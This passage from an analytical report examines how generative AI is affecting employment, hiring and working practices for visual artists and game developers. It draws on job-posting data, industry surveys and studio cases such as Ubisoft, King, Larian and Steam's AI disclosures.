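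Job postings for graphic designers held up far better than those for 3D and effects artists, which makes AI a less convincing explanation. In the Remote Labor Index, agents produced acceptable logos and static advertisements well before they could handle animation or detailed 3D models. If AI were the main cause, postings for graphic designers should have fared worse. A slump in games and film explains the difference better, although studios can use AI tools to speed up their own artists' work long before an agent can do a whole project.

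Postings for directing roles held steady in the same comparison and did not make up for the lost production roles, which gives little support to the hope that artists will move up into directing. Job postings may miss some of the change, however, because a studio that turns its own illustrators into directors of AI systems does not need to advertise a job.

Employers may instead be asking people in existing jobs to direct AI systems. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that the share of US creative postings that asked for AI skills rose from 10 to 15 per cent between September 2025 and April 2026. Graphic designers accounted for 11 per cent of those postings, video editors for 10 per cent and art directors for 5 per cent. Adobe also reports 8 per cent more creative postings over the period, but it switched data suppliers between the two counts, so the increase may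 not be real. Adobe sells AI tools to these artists, so it has an interest in finding that AI redistributes their work without replacing them.

### Entry-level hiring

The best evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most AI-exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

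The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people rather than from dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Part of it predates ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they control for occupations' education requirements. The ADP sample leaves out freelancers and overrepresents large firms, and the main exposure scores are again for language models. If the same gap is opening among artists, though, it is an early sign of a future shortage of directors.

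Entry-level hiring of graphic designers in the UK fell by 28 per cent over a year in which all UK hiring fell by 14 per cent, according to LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit's *Entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), which the government published in June. Relative to all hiring, that is a fall of about 16 per cent (0.72 / 0.86 = 0.84). The brief warns against drawing conclusions about AI yet. Entry-level hiring in general fell about as much as other hiring, so the fall for designers is not simply part of a wider collapse in junior jobs.

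British advertising agencies also seem to be training fewer people. Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* cites an annual survey by the advertising trade body IPA, in which the share of agencies that had employed a graduate trainee in the previous year fell from 56 to 43.4 per cent. This figure doesn't show how many trainees the agencies employed.

Employers may also be asking more of the juniors they do hire. In an analysis by the consultancy PwC, reported by Fortune (2026), 52 per cent of the new skills in entry-level postings for the most AI-exposed occupations were usually associated with experienced workers, compared with 7 per cent for the least exposed occupations. An art graduate might need to show judgement that junior production jobs used to teach.

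US job postings also favour experienced workers. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), senior postings in May 2026 were 13.5 per cent above their January 2025 level, while entry-level postings were 6.3 per cent below theirs. Something other than AI must account for part of the shift, because the entry-level share of postings fell by 5.2 percentage points in healthcare between 2019 and 2025 but by only about one point in tech, which is far more exposed to AI.

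Analysts who look at total hiring mostly find little effect. Liu and Webber's *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (2026) found no reduction in postings in US firms or industries that had adopted more AI. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) found little sign of a separate AI-driven decline in exposed occupations. In Texas, however, the Dallas Fed found that existing firms with more exposed jobs had cut postings by 8 to 9 per cent by early 2026. The effect on young workers can be large even when the effect on total hiring is small or zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in their sample grew by about 4 per cent.

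### Other causes of job losses

Games, film and advertising companies had several reasons besides generative AI to cut jobs after 2022. Games companies had hired heavily while people were stuck at home during the pandemic, and then demand cooled. Streaming services that had spent freely to win subscribers came under pressure to make a profit. Tax credits drew film production to other countries. The US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent in 2023, which made it more expensive to finance a game or film years before it earned anything. In advertising, Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic in 2025, and merged agencies rarely need duplicate departments.

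Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data:

| Main cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| End of the games boom | Programmers and testers lose work along with artists, and other industries are largely spared |
| Streaming cuts | Fewer productions start, but each uses about as many artist hours as before |
| Production moving abroad | Artist hours fall in the US and rise elsewhere |
| Higher interest rates | Firms that depend on outside money cut most, and hiring recovers as rates fall |
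| Agency mergers | Merged agencies cut most, including managers and art directors |
| Generative systems | Production hours per finished shot or picture fall, mostly at firms that use the systems |

For film, a simple identity separates three of these causes. The number of artist hours worked in a country is

L = P × h × d

where P is the number of productions, h is the artist hours each one needs, and d is the share of those hours worked in that country. Suppose US effects work falls by 40 per cent. If the number of productions fell by 25 per cent and the US share of the hours by 20 per cent, the whole loss is explained (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60) and AI need not have saved any hours. If the number of productions stayed the same, hours per production must have fallen by 25 per cent. Even that could mean that films had fewer effects shots, so the most useful number is artist hours per comparable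 shot.

Effects vendors estimate this number whenever they bid for work shot by shot, but they have little reason to publish it. Film credits are public but list names, not hours. Counts of US rotoscoping jobs would be a poor substitute because vendors were already sending that work to India.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have tested some of the general explanations. They still find a gap for young workers after excluding technology firms and computer occupations, and after controlling for remote work and occupations' exposure to interest-rate rises. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. These results suggest that interest rates don't fully explain the gap for young workers in general, but the tests don't cover streaming budgets, film production abroad or agency mergers.

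Comparing studios that use AI with studios that don't would help, but financial trouble could distort the results. A studio short of money may buy AI tools and dismiss artists in the same month, so AI use would coincide with job losses even if the tools saved no work. A more convincing comparison would use studios whose access to AI changed for reasons unrelated to their finances, such as a union contract or a publisher's ban on generated art. Researchers would need timesheets from before and after the change that include freelancers and record production and direction hours separately.

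## Surveys and interviews with artists and developers

Employment statistics rarely show whether artists use generative AI or what they think of it. Researchers ask them directly in surveys and interviews, and many artists describe a much gloomier situation than the earnings figures show.

### What game developers use AI for

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual trade event in San Francisco, has surveyed the games industry for more than a decade. It published its latest survey, *State of the Game Industry* (2026), in November. About 2,600 people took part, 63 per cent of them living in the US. GamesRadar+'s *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year* reports that 40 per cent of respondents use generative AI at work. The figure was 44 per cent outside the US, which implies about 38 per cent inside it, so the overrepresentation of Americans lowers the overall figure only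 slightly.

In the GDC survey, the most common use of AI was research and brainstorming, at 73 per cent, while only 8 per cent used it for production art or final game assets. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026) reports that these are shares of AI users, who made up 40 per cent of respondents. About 29 per cent of everyone surveyed therefore used AI for research and brainstorming, and about 3 per cent for production art or final game assets.

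| Task | % of AI users | % of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 73 | 29 |
| Data analysis and summaries | 62 | 25 |
| Writing or debugging code | 56 | 22 |
| Proofreading and editing | 42 | 17 |
| Concept art and visual ideas | 22 | 9 |
| Promotional images or video | 11 | 4 |
| Production art and final assets | 8 | 3 |

The 3 per cent figure understates use among artists, since most respondents are programmers, designers, producers or business staff who would not make final art. Visual and technical artists made up 16 per cent of the previous sample. If their share was the same in November and everyone who used AI for final art was an artist, then about a fifth of the artists used it this way. That is an upper limit, because solo developers and marketers make assets too. By their own account, then, most games artists were not yet directing systems that produce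 finished work.

Some people may not admit to using AI. A game designer in California wrote in an earlier GDC survey, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash". GDC treats written answers as anonymous, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

### Opinions by job and over time

The previous edition, GDC's *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), came out in January and gives more detail by job. Artists were the most negative of the larger groups, with 64 per cent believing that generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry, compared with 63 per cent of game designers and writers and 59 per cent of programmers. The survey sampled only about 370 artists, so the one-point gap between artists and designers is not meaningful, but artists were clearly more negative than respondents as a whole.

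In January, business staff (58 per cent) and upper management (47 per cent), who often do not make games themselves, were more likely to use AI than lower-level staff (29 per cent). Executives were more than twice as likely as the average respondent to call AI's effect positive, but only 19 per cent did. If these managers decide which tools a studio adopts, many of the artists who have to use them will disagree with the choice.

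Opinion has turned sharply against generative AI since 2024.

| Effect on the industry, % of respondents | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 21 | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Mixed | 57 | 51 | 30 | 35 |
| Negative | 18 | 30 | 52 | 55 |

The largest change came at the same time as GDC redesigned the survey. In GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*, GDC's Beth Elderkin describes a new platform that chooses questions to suit each person's job, location and employment status. GDC also tried to reach more marketers, executives and investors, and warned readers against direct comparisons with earlier years. But executives were more favourable to AI than other respondents, so adding more of them should have lowered the share of respondents with a negative view. That share had also risen by 12 points before the redesign. The upward trend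 is therefore believable, although the true increase may be larger or smaller than the reported jump from 30 to 52 per cent.

Between the two 2026 editions of the GDC survey, AI use rose from 36 to 40 per cent and negative views rose from 52 to 55 per cent. Both rises could be due to chance, because GDC gave a margin of error of 3 points in January, which makes the margin for the difference between two such surveys about 4 points (3 × √2).

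Another survey of developers, run by GDC's research partner Omdia and a group called the Game Developer Collective, found a recent fall in use. Outlook Respawn's *Survey Indicates Falling Generative AI Use Among Game Developers* (2026) reports use at 24 per cent in late 2024, 36 per cent in early 2025 and 29 per cent in early 2026. The last figure is close to the 30 per cent that GDC found among people at game studios in January. GDC's figure for publishers, marketing agencies and support companies was 58 per cent, so a survey limited to developers should give a lower figure than one that includes the whole industry.

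The fall from 36 to 29 per cent remains unexplained. Some developers may have stopped using tools that disappointed them, or a different mix of people may have answered. Either way, the two surveys don't show that use inside studios is rising quickly. Outlook Respawn also cites much higher figures, including 51 per cent of games companies in Japan, but a company can count as a user even if only a few of its staff use the tools.

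### What the surveys show about layoffs

In GDC's November survey, 34 per cent of respondents had lost a job to layoffs in the previous two years, up from 28 per cent in the January survey. The November rate was 39 per cent in the US and 26 per cent elsewhere, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. Americans made up 54 per cent of the January sample and 63 per cent of the November sample. With January's share of Americans, the November rate would have been 33 per cent (0.54 × 39 + 0.46 × 26), so the larger American share accounts for only about one point of the six-point rise. More than half of those who lost jobs had not found another.

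In January, GDC asked people affected by layoffs to choose up to three reasons that their company gave. Only 6 per cent chose automation or AI, compared with 43 per cent for restructuring and 38 per cent each for budget cuts and market conditions. Companies have reasons to hide AI's role in layoffs, and "restructuring" is vague enough that it could include it. Still, the 34 per cent is mainly evidence of a bad job market with several causes, and shouldn't be read as the share of workers AI has replaced.

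Managers gave a very different answer in an older survey, *Future Unscripted*, published in January 2024. The consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 executives and managers in film, television, music and games, and three-quarters said that generative AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or consolidate jobs. CVL estimated that AI would affect about 204,000 US entertainment jobs within three years.

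Managers know more than their staff about why a job disappeared, but "consolidate" can mean merging two vacant jobs as well as dismissing an artist. The managers answered in late 2023, when image generators were still unreliable and video generators barely usable, so many may have described plans or hopes more than work that AI had taken over. Groups representing artists, including the Animation Guild, commissioned the survey. The forecast is hard to check, even now that the three years are almost over, because a job can be affected without being lost.

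### A survey of 378 visual artists

Jiang and colleagues surveyed only people who earn money from visual art, whereas GDC surveys a whole industry. Between October 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 378 people, including illustrators, designers, animators, 3D artists and some tattoo artists. About three-quarters earned most of their income from art.

Ninety-nine per cent of respondents disliked generative AI, and 92 per cent disliked it strongly. Eighty-five per cent never used it in their work, and 88 per cent never used image generators. Even so, 45 per cent came across AI-generated images in their practice every day.

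The answers about careers were more mixed. Fifty-four per cent said generative AI had reduced their income, while 43 per cent reported no effect. Thirty-three per cent said expected turnaround times had become shorter, but 65 per cent had seen no change. Eighty per cent believed that they competed with generative AI. Sixty-one per cent were negative about the future of their careers. The 17 per cent who were positive often thought customers would continue to value handmade work.

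The first author, a professional illustrator, found most participants by asking artists in their own social network to share a form on Bluesky, Instagram, Discord and other sites. Applicants had to prove that they were artists, for example with a portfolio. This kept out impostors but did not balance the range of opinions. Artists tend to follow people they agree with, and an illustrator who uses Midjourney every day might never have seen the invitation or might have expected a hostile reception.

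A simple calculation shows which findings are most sensitive to this. Suppose people who would give a certain answer were k times as likely to take part as everyone else. If a share s of participants gave that answer, the true share among artists would be

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The table uses k = 5, which is an illustration and not an estimate.

| Answer | Share in the survey, % | True share if k = 5, % |
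|---|---|---|
| Dislikes generative AI | 99 | 95 |
| Never uses it for work | 85 | 53 |
| Has a lower income because of it | 54 | 19 |
| Has shorter deadlines | 33 | 9 |

This strong bias makes the finding that most artists have lost income unreliable, but not the finding that artists dislike AI. Artists may also misjudge why they lost income, because a freelancer whose client stops sending work rarely learns whether the client bought an AI subscription, cut the budget or hired somebody else. Makridis found no clear fall in American artists' earnings up to 2024. Both results could be correct if the losses came later or fell mainly on freelancers like those surveyed, but an unrepresentative survey sample is at least as likely to explain the difference.

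### Adobe's more cheerful results

Adobe, which sells AI tools to artists, surveyed 1,433 people in the US and UK at the end of April 2026 and got almost the opposite result. Of the creative professionals, 85.6 per cent were positive about AI on balance. The sample had 606 creative professionals (403 in the US and 203 in the UK) and 827 "creators", a group that includes hobbyists.

Differences in willingness to answer can't easily explain the contrast. If both surveys drew on the same population, artists who dislike AI would have had to be almost 600 times as likely as other artists to join the first one to produce 99 per cent dislike there and 85.6 per cent approval in the other. The two surveys must have reached different groups or measured different things. Adobe's professionals include photographers and video editors, who have used automatic retouching for years, while the participants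 quoted by Jiang and colleagues are mostly illustrators, designers and 3D artists. Adobe also asked about particular tasks, and someone may like a tool that removes a lamp post from a photograph but hate the idea of generated illustrations.

Adobe kept its brand out of the questionnaire, which should have made respondents less inclined to please the sponsor. However, it chose the questions and the headlines, and does not explain how it recruited people. The answers least flattering to AI are therefore among the more convincing. Even in this favourable sample, 46.2 per cent of professionals in the US and 51.2 per cent in the UK were likely to call AI a threat to their profession.

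Adobe also found that professionals use AI mainly at the start and end of a project. In the US, 81.7 per cent rated AI highly capable of helping with brainstorming. Among photography professionals, 57.6 per cent made substantial use of generative AI to remove distracting objects, and 50 per cent to combine several images. In video, 48.6 per cent of US creators used it substantially for visual effects, but creators include hobbyists, so this figure is weak evidence about effects companies that work on feature films. Only 13.3 per cent of US video professionals used AI substantially for filming.

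Adobe concludes from this pattern that artists' work is moving towards selecting, directing, dealing with clients and taking responsibility for the result, much as the forecast predicts. But Adobe surveyed people only once and acknowledges that it has no data on how their time has shifted. People who use AI for the first and last steps may spend a larger share of their day on the middle steps only because the others got shorter, as in the worked example of artists' hours.

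### Directing a system in daily work

Interviews show what directing AI models involves better than percentages do. *Beyond Replacement or Augmentation* (2025) draws on interviews with managers and staff at 12 advertising agencies in the US and Canada, conducted between May and August 2024. It found that copywriters, designers and art directors prompted text, image and video models themselves, in teams that still had creative directors above them and client managers beside them. Agencies judged the results partly by whether they gave a brand a human personality that customers could connect with. Nobody can specify that requirement to a model as precisely as an image size, so someone has to judge each version.

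Correcting AI output is much of the work of using generative AI in games. *Generative AI in Game Development* describes a study in which three Austrian experts did design exercises with AI. The AI helped them find initial ideas, but its output needed extensive refinement before anyone could use it in production. Three people are too few to show how common this is, and the tools have improved since the study. Even now, though, few games professionals use AI for final art.

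Artists also complain about trial and error. *GenTune* (2025) presents a tool meant to help artists who design game and film environments trace parts of an image back to words in the prompt and refine them. The tool produces reference pictures for discussion, not finished assets. Most of the participants had formal art training and were already expected to use generative AI at work. *GenTune* warns that if designers become more efficient, clients may ask for more, which it calls a "treadmill" effect.

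A third of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues reported shorter turnaround times. A film director told Adobe that commercial pitches now have to be ready within two or three days. If a client shortens a ten-day job to five days because AI can help, an artist who uses AI gains no free time, and one who refuses has to work twice as fast. The client or employer then benefits from the higher productivity.

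### Clients who arrive with generated pictures

Artists who never use an image generator may still have to work from its output. A 3D artist told Jiang and colleagues about clients who supplied generated images as a starting point. This reverses the forecast that artists would direct the system while it did the production work, because here the client directs the system and the artist makes its output usable.

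A client who can't draw can use an AI-generated image to show the artist what they have in mind, which can save a conversation. But the image can also contain impossible anatomy, or armour that no animator could move, and the client may have grown attached to these details. The artist then has to explain why the design won't work, and may lose some of the freedom that used to come with the first sketch.

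Artists also use AI to show ideas to clients. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed Chinese digital painters over time. One participant described giving a rough idea to an AI in 2024 and showing the client the resulting sketch, without needing to draw it. Another found AI very convenient for background images. AI replaced some of these painters' production work early in a job, while they kept control of the client's brief.

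Several of Adobe's respondents were making fewer social media pictures because clients now generated their own. Others said clients were strict about AI in finished advertisements. One art director said her team could use AI for storyboards and mock-ups but not to generate people in the final ad. These rules protect some production work for now, but clients can change them well before artists have time to retrain.

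### Pressure from managers and colleagues

About a third of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues had superiors or clients who encouraged them to use AI, a third had superiors or clients who discouraged it, and 32 per cent had neither. Artists whose bosses encouraged AI use tended to be employees, while freelancers more often had clients who worried about copyright, quality or their reputation. One participant's former boss had told staff that those who "want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", although departments that tried it reported mixed results.

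The same split between large and small employers appears in games. In November, 27 per cent of developers at big-budget (AAA) studios felt encouraged or pressured to use AI, compared with 9 per cent at independent studios, according to the Taiwanese news article *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI* (林, 2026). Being required to use AI seems rarer. In January, about 6 per cent of GDC's respondents worked for companies that made AI tools mandatory, while 16 per cent worked for companies that banned them.

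Some artists feel forced to use AI even without a formal rule. One of the Chinese painters disliked AI art but felt there was no choice, because colleagues were already using it and it could finish in a minute what took ten days by hand. An artist in Ukraine told GDC, "I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired". The AI users counted in surveys therefore include some who would stop if they could, and a rise in use is poor evidence that artists have come to like the tools.

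### Proving that a person made the picture

Some artists who refuse to use AI now spend unpaid time proving that they didn't use it. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that people online now look at pictures to work out whether AI made them. Another artist had seen people who don't use AI falsely accused of using it, and now records the making of most pieces as proof.

Artists can lose work if they get a reputation for using generative AI. One illustrator and concept artist said that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone caught using AI in a serious field. Proof of working without it can also attract clients. Another illustrator said that some clients chose them partly for not using generative AI, and a third said they had gained customers since generated pictures became common. It is uncertain how many artists can make a living from this preference, since most of the evidence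 comes from artists who have benefited from it.

Some creative directors use AI to test their own originality. One told Adobe that the team thinks of ideas for a client, then gives the brief to an AI and starts again if the AI produces any of the same ideas. The team does more creative work as a result, and the client probably gets a less predictable campaign. This method is also a practical response to Ju and Aral's finding that people with AI partners write more uniform advertisements.

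### Loss of skill and of satisfaction

In the November survey, several respondents told GDC that using generative AI might weaken their skills, a concern GDC had not recorded in previous years. 林 (2026), in *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場*, reports particular concern that young developers who rely on AI will fail to develop essential skills. These are fears rather than measured effects, and testing them would require comparing how well artists draw, model or judge work after a few years with and without the tools.

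Young people preparing for these careers disagree about what they need to learn. In January, 39 per cent of the roughly 50 students GDC surveyed used AI, and one game design student in Illinois thought using it would defeat the purpose of studying. Adobe surveyed people who planned to enter creative work within two years, and 77 per cent of the Americans rated AI as extremely or very important to their future careers. Most of them were changing careers, often from engineering or finance, and 56 per cent had no formal creative education. They are more like the untrained people whom Zhou expects to start making pictures than like art students, and they have more to gain from a system that supplies the skills they lack.

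Experienced artists sometimes lose satisfaction even when the tool works. A graphic designer told Adobe that posters made with AI looked good but felt like cheating. Several of the Chinese painters had settled into using AI as a practical aid by 2024, but by 2025 some had begun to question the value of their work. "I have no meaning anymore", one said, because AI "can do everything". This loss doesn't show up in pay or job counts, but it matters to the forecast. Some artists chose the profession because they like making pictures, and they may leave if the job is reduced to directing a system.

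## Reports from game studios

Surveys average the answers of thousands of developers, so they show little about what happened at any one company. Most accounts of individual studios come from the companies or from staff who were losing their jobs.

### Ubisoft and Motherbrain

On 19 November 2026 Ubisoft, the French publisher of *Assassin's Creed*, announced Motherbrain, a subsidiary for generative AI. The same day it confirmed 166 job cuts at its studios in Montreal and Quebec City.

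Motherbrain works on AI that runs during play, not on tools for making art. Ubisoft's financial report, quoted in GamesRadar+'s *Down 1,100 staff in 6 months, Ubisoft dumps its money*, lists computer-controlled characters with memory and "AI game masters" that manage large game worlds. The team previously made *Teammates*, an experimental shooter in which players give spoken orders to two robot companions, according to Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026). Ubisoft has not disclosed how many people work at Motherbrain, what it costs or when a finished game will use its technology.

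In a statement printed in Gematsu's *Ubisoft lays off 166 staff at Montreal and Quebec studios* (2026), a Ubisoft spokesperson attributed the layoffs to production needs that were changing as the company's range of games evolved, and did not mention AI. A source told IGN that the cuts affected people whose projects Ubisoft had cancelled or refocused, and others it could not reassign because it had fewer games in development. 24matins' *Ubisoft sacrifie des emplois et accélère sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the lost jobs as mostly in production and support.

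None of these sources reports that AI replaced the 166 people, and Gamereactor notes that Ubisoft does not link the two announcements. Kerr (2026), in *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, leaves readers to decide whether they are related. Kerr comes closest to linking them by writing that Motherbrain is meant to support a "shrinking workforce", but that remark is about the future and does not explain the cuts.

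Ubisoft had been shrinking for years before it set up Motherbrain. Its headcount fell from 20,700 in September 2022 to 15,500 in September 2026, a net loss of a quarter of its staff. The 166 cuts are in addition to this loss. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) cites an estimate of about 44,000 layoffs across the games industry between 2022 and 2025. Quarterly early-stage investment in game development fell by about 85 per cent between its 2021 peak and the end of 2025.

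Ubisoft's artists may still be affected by other AI tools. GamesRadar+ says it is unclear how much big-budget studios already use generative AI to make their games. Tencent's and ByteDance's character generators are a more direct challenge to artists than Motherbrain, but the technical papers about them don't show how many artists the two companies employ.

### King's level designers

Workers made a much more direct claim about AI at King, the Microsoft-owned company behind *Candy Crush Saga*. In May 2025, when the game had more than 18,700 levels, Fortune (2025) reported on how King used AI to help designers create new levels and update old ones. King said that a first pass by AI freed the designers' time, which is close to the forecast for artists.

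That summer King prepared to cut about 200 staff. In MobileGamer.biz's *Laid off King staff set to be replaced by the AI tools*, several of them anonymously claimed that AI tools they had built and trained would in effect replace many of the people leaving. One, quoted in ScreenHub's *Candy Crush studio King is allegedly replacing staff with AI*, said that "most of level design has been wiped" and that King was removing copywriters because AI could do their work.

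AI was probably not the reason for all 200 job cuts. They were part of much wider layoffs at Microsoft, and VGC's *Laid off King staff are reportedly being replaced by AI tools* reports that middle managers were among the groups most affected. About 50 of those leaving worked on another game, *Farm Heroes Saga*, whose London team lost half its members, including some leaders. A tool that drafts puzzle levels doesn't do a manager's job, so King may have decided to spend less on that game.

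The workers knew what the tools could do, but they were angry and were predicting what would happen after they left. King's records could show whether they were right. If the remaining designers released as many levels as before and players liked them as much, the tools had replaced people. If King released fewer levels, it had mostly cut its output.

The case is only indirect evidence about artists, because software can test a puzzle level by playing it thousands of times to check that it is neither impossible nor too easy, and no such test exists for a character's face. Still, these designers had learned to work through AI, as the forecast recommends, and by their account it did not protect their jobs.

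### How fast studios should adopt new tools

Rod Humble and Luke Dicken disagreed about the pace of adoption at the GamesBeat Next conference in November 2026. Humble, whose company Megastructure has AI agents write and test game features, said there had never been a better time to be a game developer. He wants people to stay out of the code once agents are writing it. Dicken, Take-Two's former head of AI, rejected the idea of an arms race. His advice was to "shut up and ship" until the industry settles on a standard set of tools, which he expects within three to five years, according to Feld.

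Their practical advice is more similar than their moods. Humble said the software that coordinates his agents took six months of full-time coding by AI. He called it the hardest thing he had ever done and told other developers not to attempt it.

As a rough calculation, suppose that building such a system costs a studio as much as six months of its normal work. If the system then saves 10 per cent of the studio's labour, it takes five years to recover the cost, and by then Dicken's standard tools should be available. If it saves 30 per cent, the studio recovers the cost in 20 months, soon enough to help with a game already in development. Dicken's advice is therefore better for studios that expect modest savings, and Humble's enthusiasm makes more sense for those that expect large ones.

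Some studios that adopted AI early have regretted it. Charles Cecil, whose company Revolution Software makes the *Broken Sword* games, called AI "an expensive mistake", according to Woodbridge and O'Hare.

Humble's workflow covers programming and testing, so it threatens programmers and testers more directly than artists. But the pace of adoption matters to artists too. If Dicken is right, the experimental tools an artist masters at one studio this year may be unused by 2030, while drawing and judgement will still be useful.

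### What AI changes for small teams

Independent developers often have no money for artists, testers or managers, so in principle they have the most to gain from cheap AI. In GDC's January survey, 86 per cent of solo developers were mainly funding their games themselves. Madanamootoo and Alla argue that AI has begun a third wave of "democratization" in games, after online stores removed the need for a publisher and cheap game engines lowered the cost of building a game.

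Their own measurements come from Gamers Home, a platform that Madanamootoo co-founded, which they declare as a conflict of interest. Its AI agent turns a description of a game into a production plan that lists the tasks, skills and tools required. The average plan had 59 detailed tasks. In logs from April 2025 to July 2026, the agent took an average of 5.1 minutes per plan across the 40 plans with full timing data. Plans cost an average of $0.58 each in an earlier batch of 34 and $0.27 in a later batch of 30.

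Madanamootoo and Alla compare this with one to two weeks of a US producer's time at about $59 an hour, or $2,400 to $4,800. On those figures, a plan has become thousands of times cheaper. The speeds and costs are believable, but the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The one to two weeks is an assumption, since nobody timed a producer on the same projects.
- The study did not compare the quality of the plans, and one user found the generated tasks good but generic.
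- Madanamootoo says that small teams usually skipped formal planning because they couldn't afford it. A developer who never hired a producer gets a plan but saves no money.

Even with a cheap plan, someone still has to make the art. The average rate in the Remote Labor Index is $22 an hour, so illustrating and animating a game that needs 1,000 hours of art would still cost $22,000. The study therefore can't show that AI lets people make games they could not otherwise afford. Generated art might make those games affordable, but the platform's logs don't measure whether it does.

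The wider case rests on the number of independent games released on Steam, the largest online store for PC games.

| Year | Independent releases on Steam | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,559 | |
| 2023 | 6,006 | +8% |
| 2024 | 8,570 | +43% |
| 2025 | 10,676 | +25% |
| 2026, to 1 July | 4,059 | |

AI could have contributed to this growth, but Madanamootoo and Alla acknowledge that the thousands of developers who lost their jobs and started their own studios could have too. They cite four matches between the platform's data and the industry's as support for their theory, including one in timing. But the platform's logs begin in April 2025, after the largest jump in releases. Early figures for 2026 also suggest a slower year, with about 8,100 releases if the pace of the first half continues.

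A developer who can now finish a game may still earn nothing from it. Of the more than 20,000 games of all kinds released on Steam in 2025, nearly half made almost no money, and only about 300 took in more than $1 million. Small studios can succeed, since the three new games that sold the most copies that year all came from small teams, but it isn't clear from the sales figures whether any of them used generated art. On this evidence, Madanamootoo and Alla conclude that AI has not made commercial success more widely available.

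### Whether freelance artists lose commissions

The effect on freelancers depends on what developers would have done without AI. An illustrator loses a commission when a small studio generates backgrounds it would have paid $2,000 for, but not when a student with no budget generates them for a first game, because the student would otherwise have used free art or not made the game.

The Steam figures show how these two effects could offset each other. For every 100 independent games released in 2022, there were 192 in 2025. Suppose all of the original 100 would have hired a freelance artist, AI made the additional 92 possible, and each commission is worth the same. If a fifth of the additional games also hire an artist, they add about 18 commissions, so freelancers as a group lose work if more than 18 of the original 100 switch to generated art. If half of the additional games hire an artist,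 that threshold rises to 46.

This calculation favours AI because it attributes all of the growth to AI. It also assumes that a self-funded beginner's new game is worth as much to an artist as an established studio's, which is unlikely.

Nobody has measured the two shares. Madanamootoo and Alla accept that AI may increase the number of projects while reducing the paid work in each, and they say illustrators are particularly exposed. Developers can find freelancers through a marketplace on their platform, but its logs record only the skills a plan requires, not whether anyone hired an artist. Comparing what artists are paid by similar small studios that do and don't use generated art would provide much better evidence than counting new games.

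### Larian withdraws AI from concept art

Players' objections to generated art can hurt a studio even when the tools cost little. Larian, the studio behind *Baldur's Gate 3*, faced such objections over its next game, *Divinity*. CGMagazine's *Larian Says It Won’t Use Generative AI For Divinity Concept Art* reports that the dispute began when Larian's chief executive, Swen Vincke, told Bloomberg about the studio's experiments with AI and seemed to imply that they were part of making concept art.

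Answering players' questions on Reddit in January 2026, Vincke said that *Divinity* would contain no generated art and that none of its existing concept art came from AI. Larian had discussed AI tools only as part of the exploration before a finished concept drawing. It would now stop using them at that stage too, so that there could be "no discussion about the origin of the art". But VGC's *Larian backtracks on AI use for Divinity concept art and writing* reports that the studio still expects generative AI to help in other areas of development.

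This account comes from Vincke, the head of the studio, and concerns the artists' tools, not their jobs. He said the studio reversed course because players doubted where the art came from, so the reversal is weak evidence about whether the tools were useful. It shows that players can influence decisions about work that never appears in the finished game. A studio with a less attentive audience might have kept using the tools without saying so.

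### AI disclosure on Steam

Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024, which lets players consider this before they buy. It has been hard to define what counts as AI, and Woodbridge and O'Hare note that Steam clarified its position more than once in January 2026. Madanamootoo and Alla reproduce the research firm Totally Human Media's counts of these disclosures.

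| Date | Games that disclose AI | Share of all games on Steam |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | about 1,000 | 1.1% |
| July 2025 | 7,818 | 7% |
| November 2025 | 10,258 | 8% |

By July, about 20 per cent of the games released on Steam in 2025 had disclosed using generative AI. Around 60 per cent of all disclosures concern visual assets. If that proportion also holds for the 2025 releases, about one new game in eight has disclosed some generated art. That is well above the 3 per cent of GDC's respondents who used AI for final art, but the Steam figure gives equal weight to a student's first game and a major studio's release.

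The true share is probably higher, because developers report their own use and Steam enforces the rule loosely. However, the tenfold rise overstates how quickly use grew, because the first count came only three months after the rule began and some developers later added disclosures to older games. The counts also don't measure how much AI a game contains. A game with one generated poster can be counted the same as one with an entirely generated cast.

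Many players are willing to buy games that disclose AI use, which have earned an estimated $660 million in total. Madanamootoo and Alla compared Steam reviews for three groups of games to find out whether players have a lower opinion of games that disclose it.

| | Released since 2024, discloses AI | Released before 2024, disclosure added later | No AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 86 | 71 | 54 |
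| Median share of positive reviews | 85.9% | 84.6% | 97.8% |
| Games with at least 80% positive reviews | 75% | 69% | 100% |

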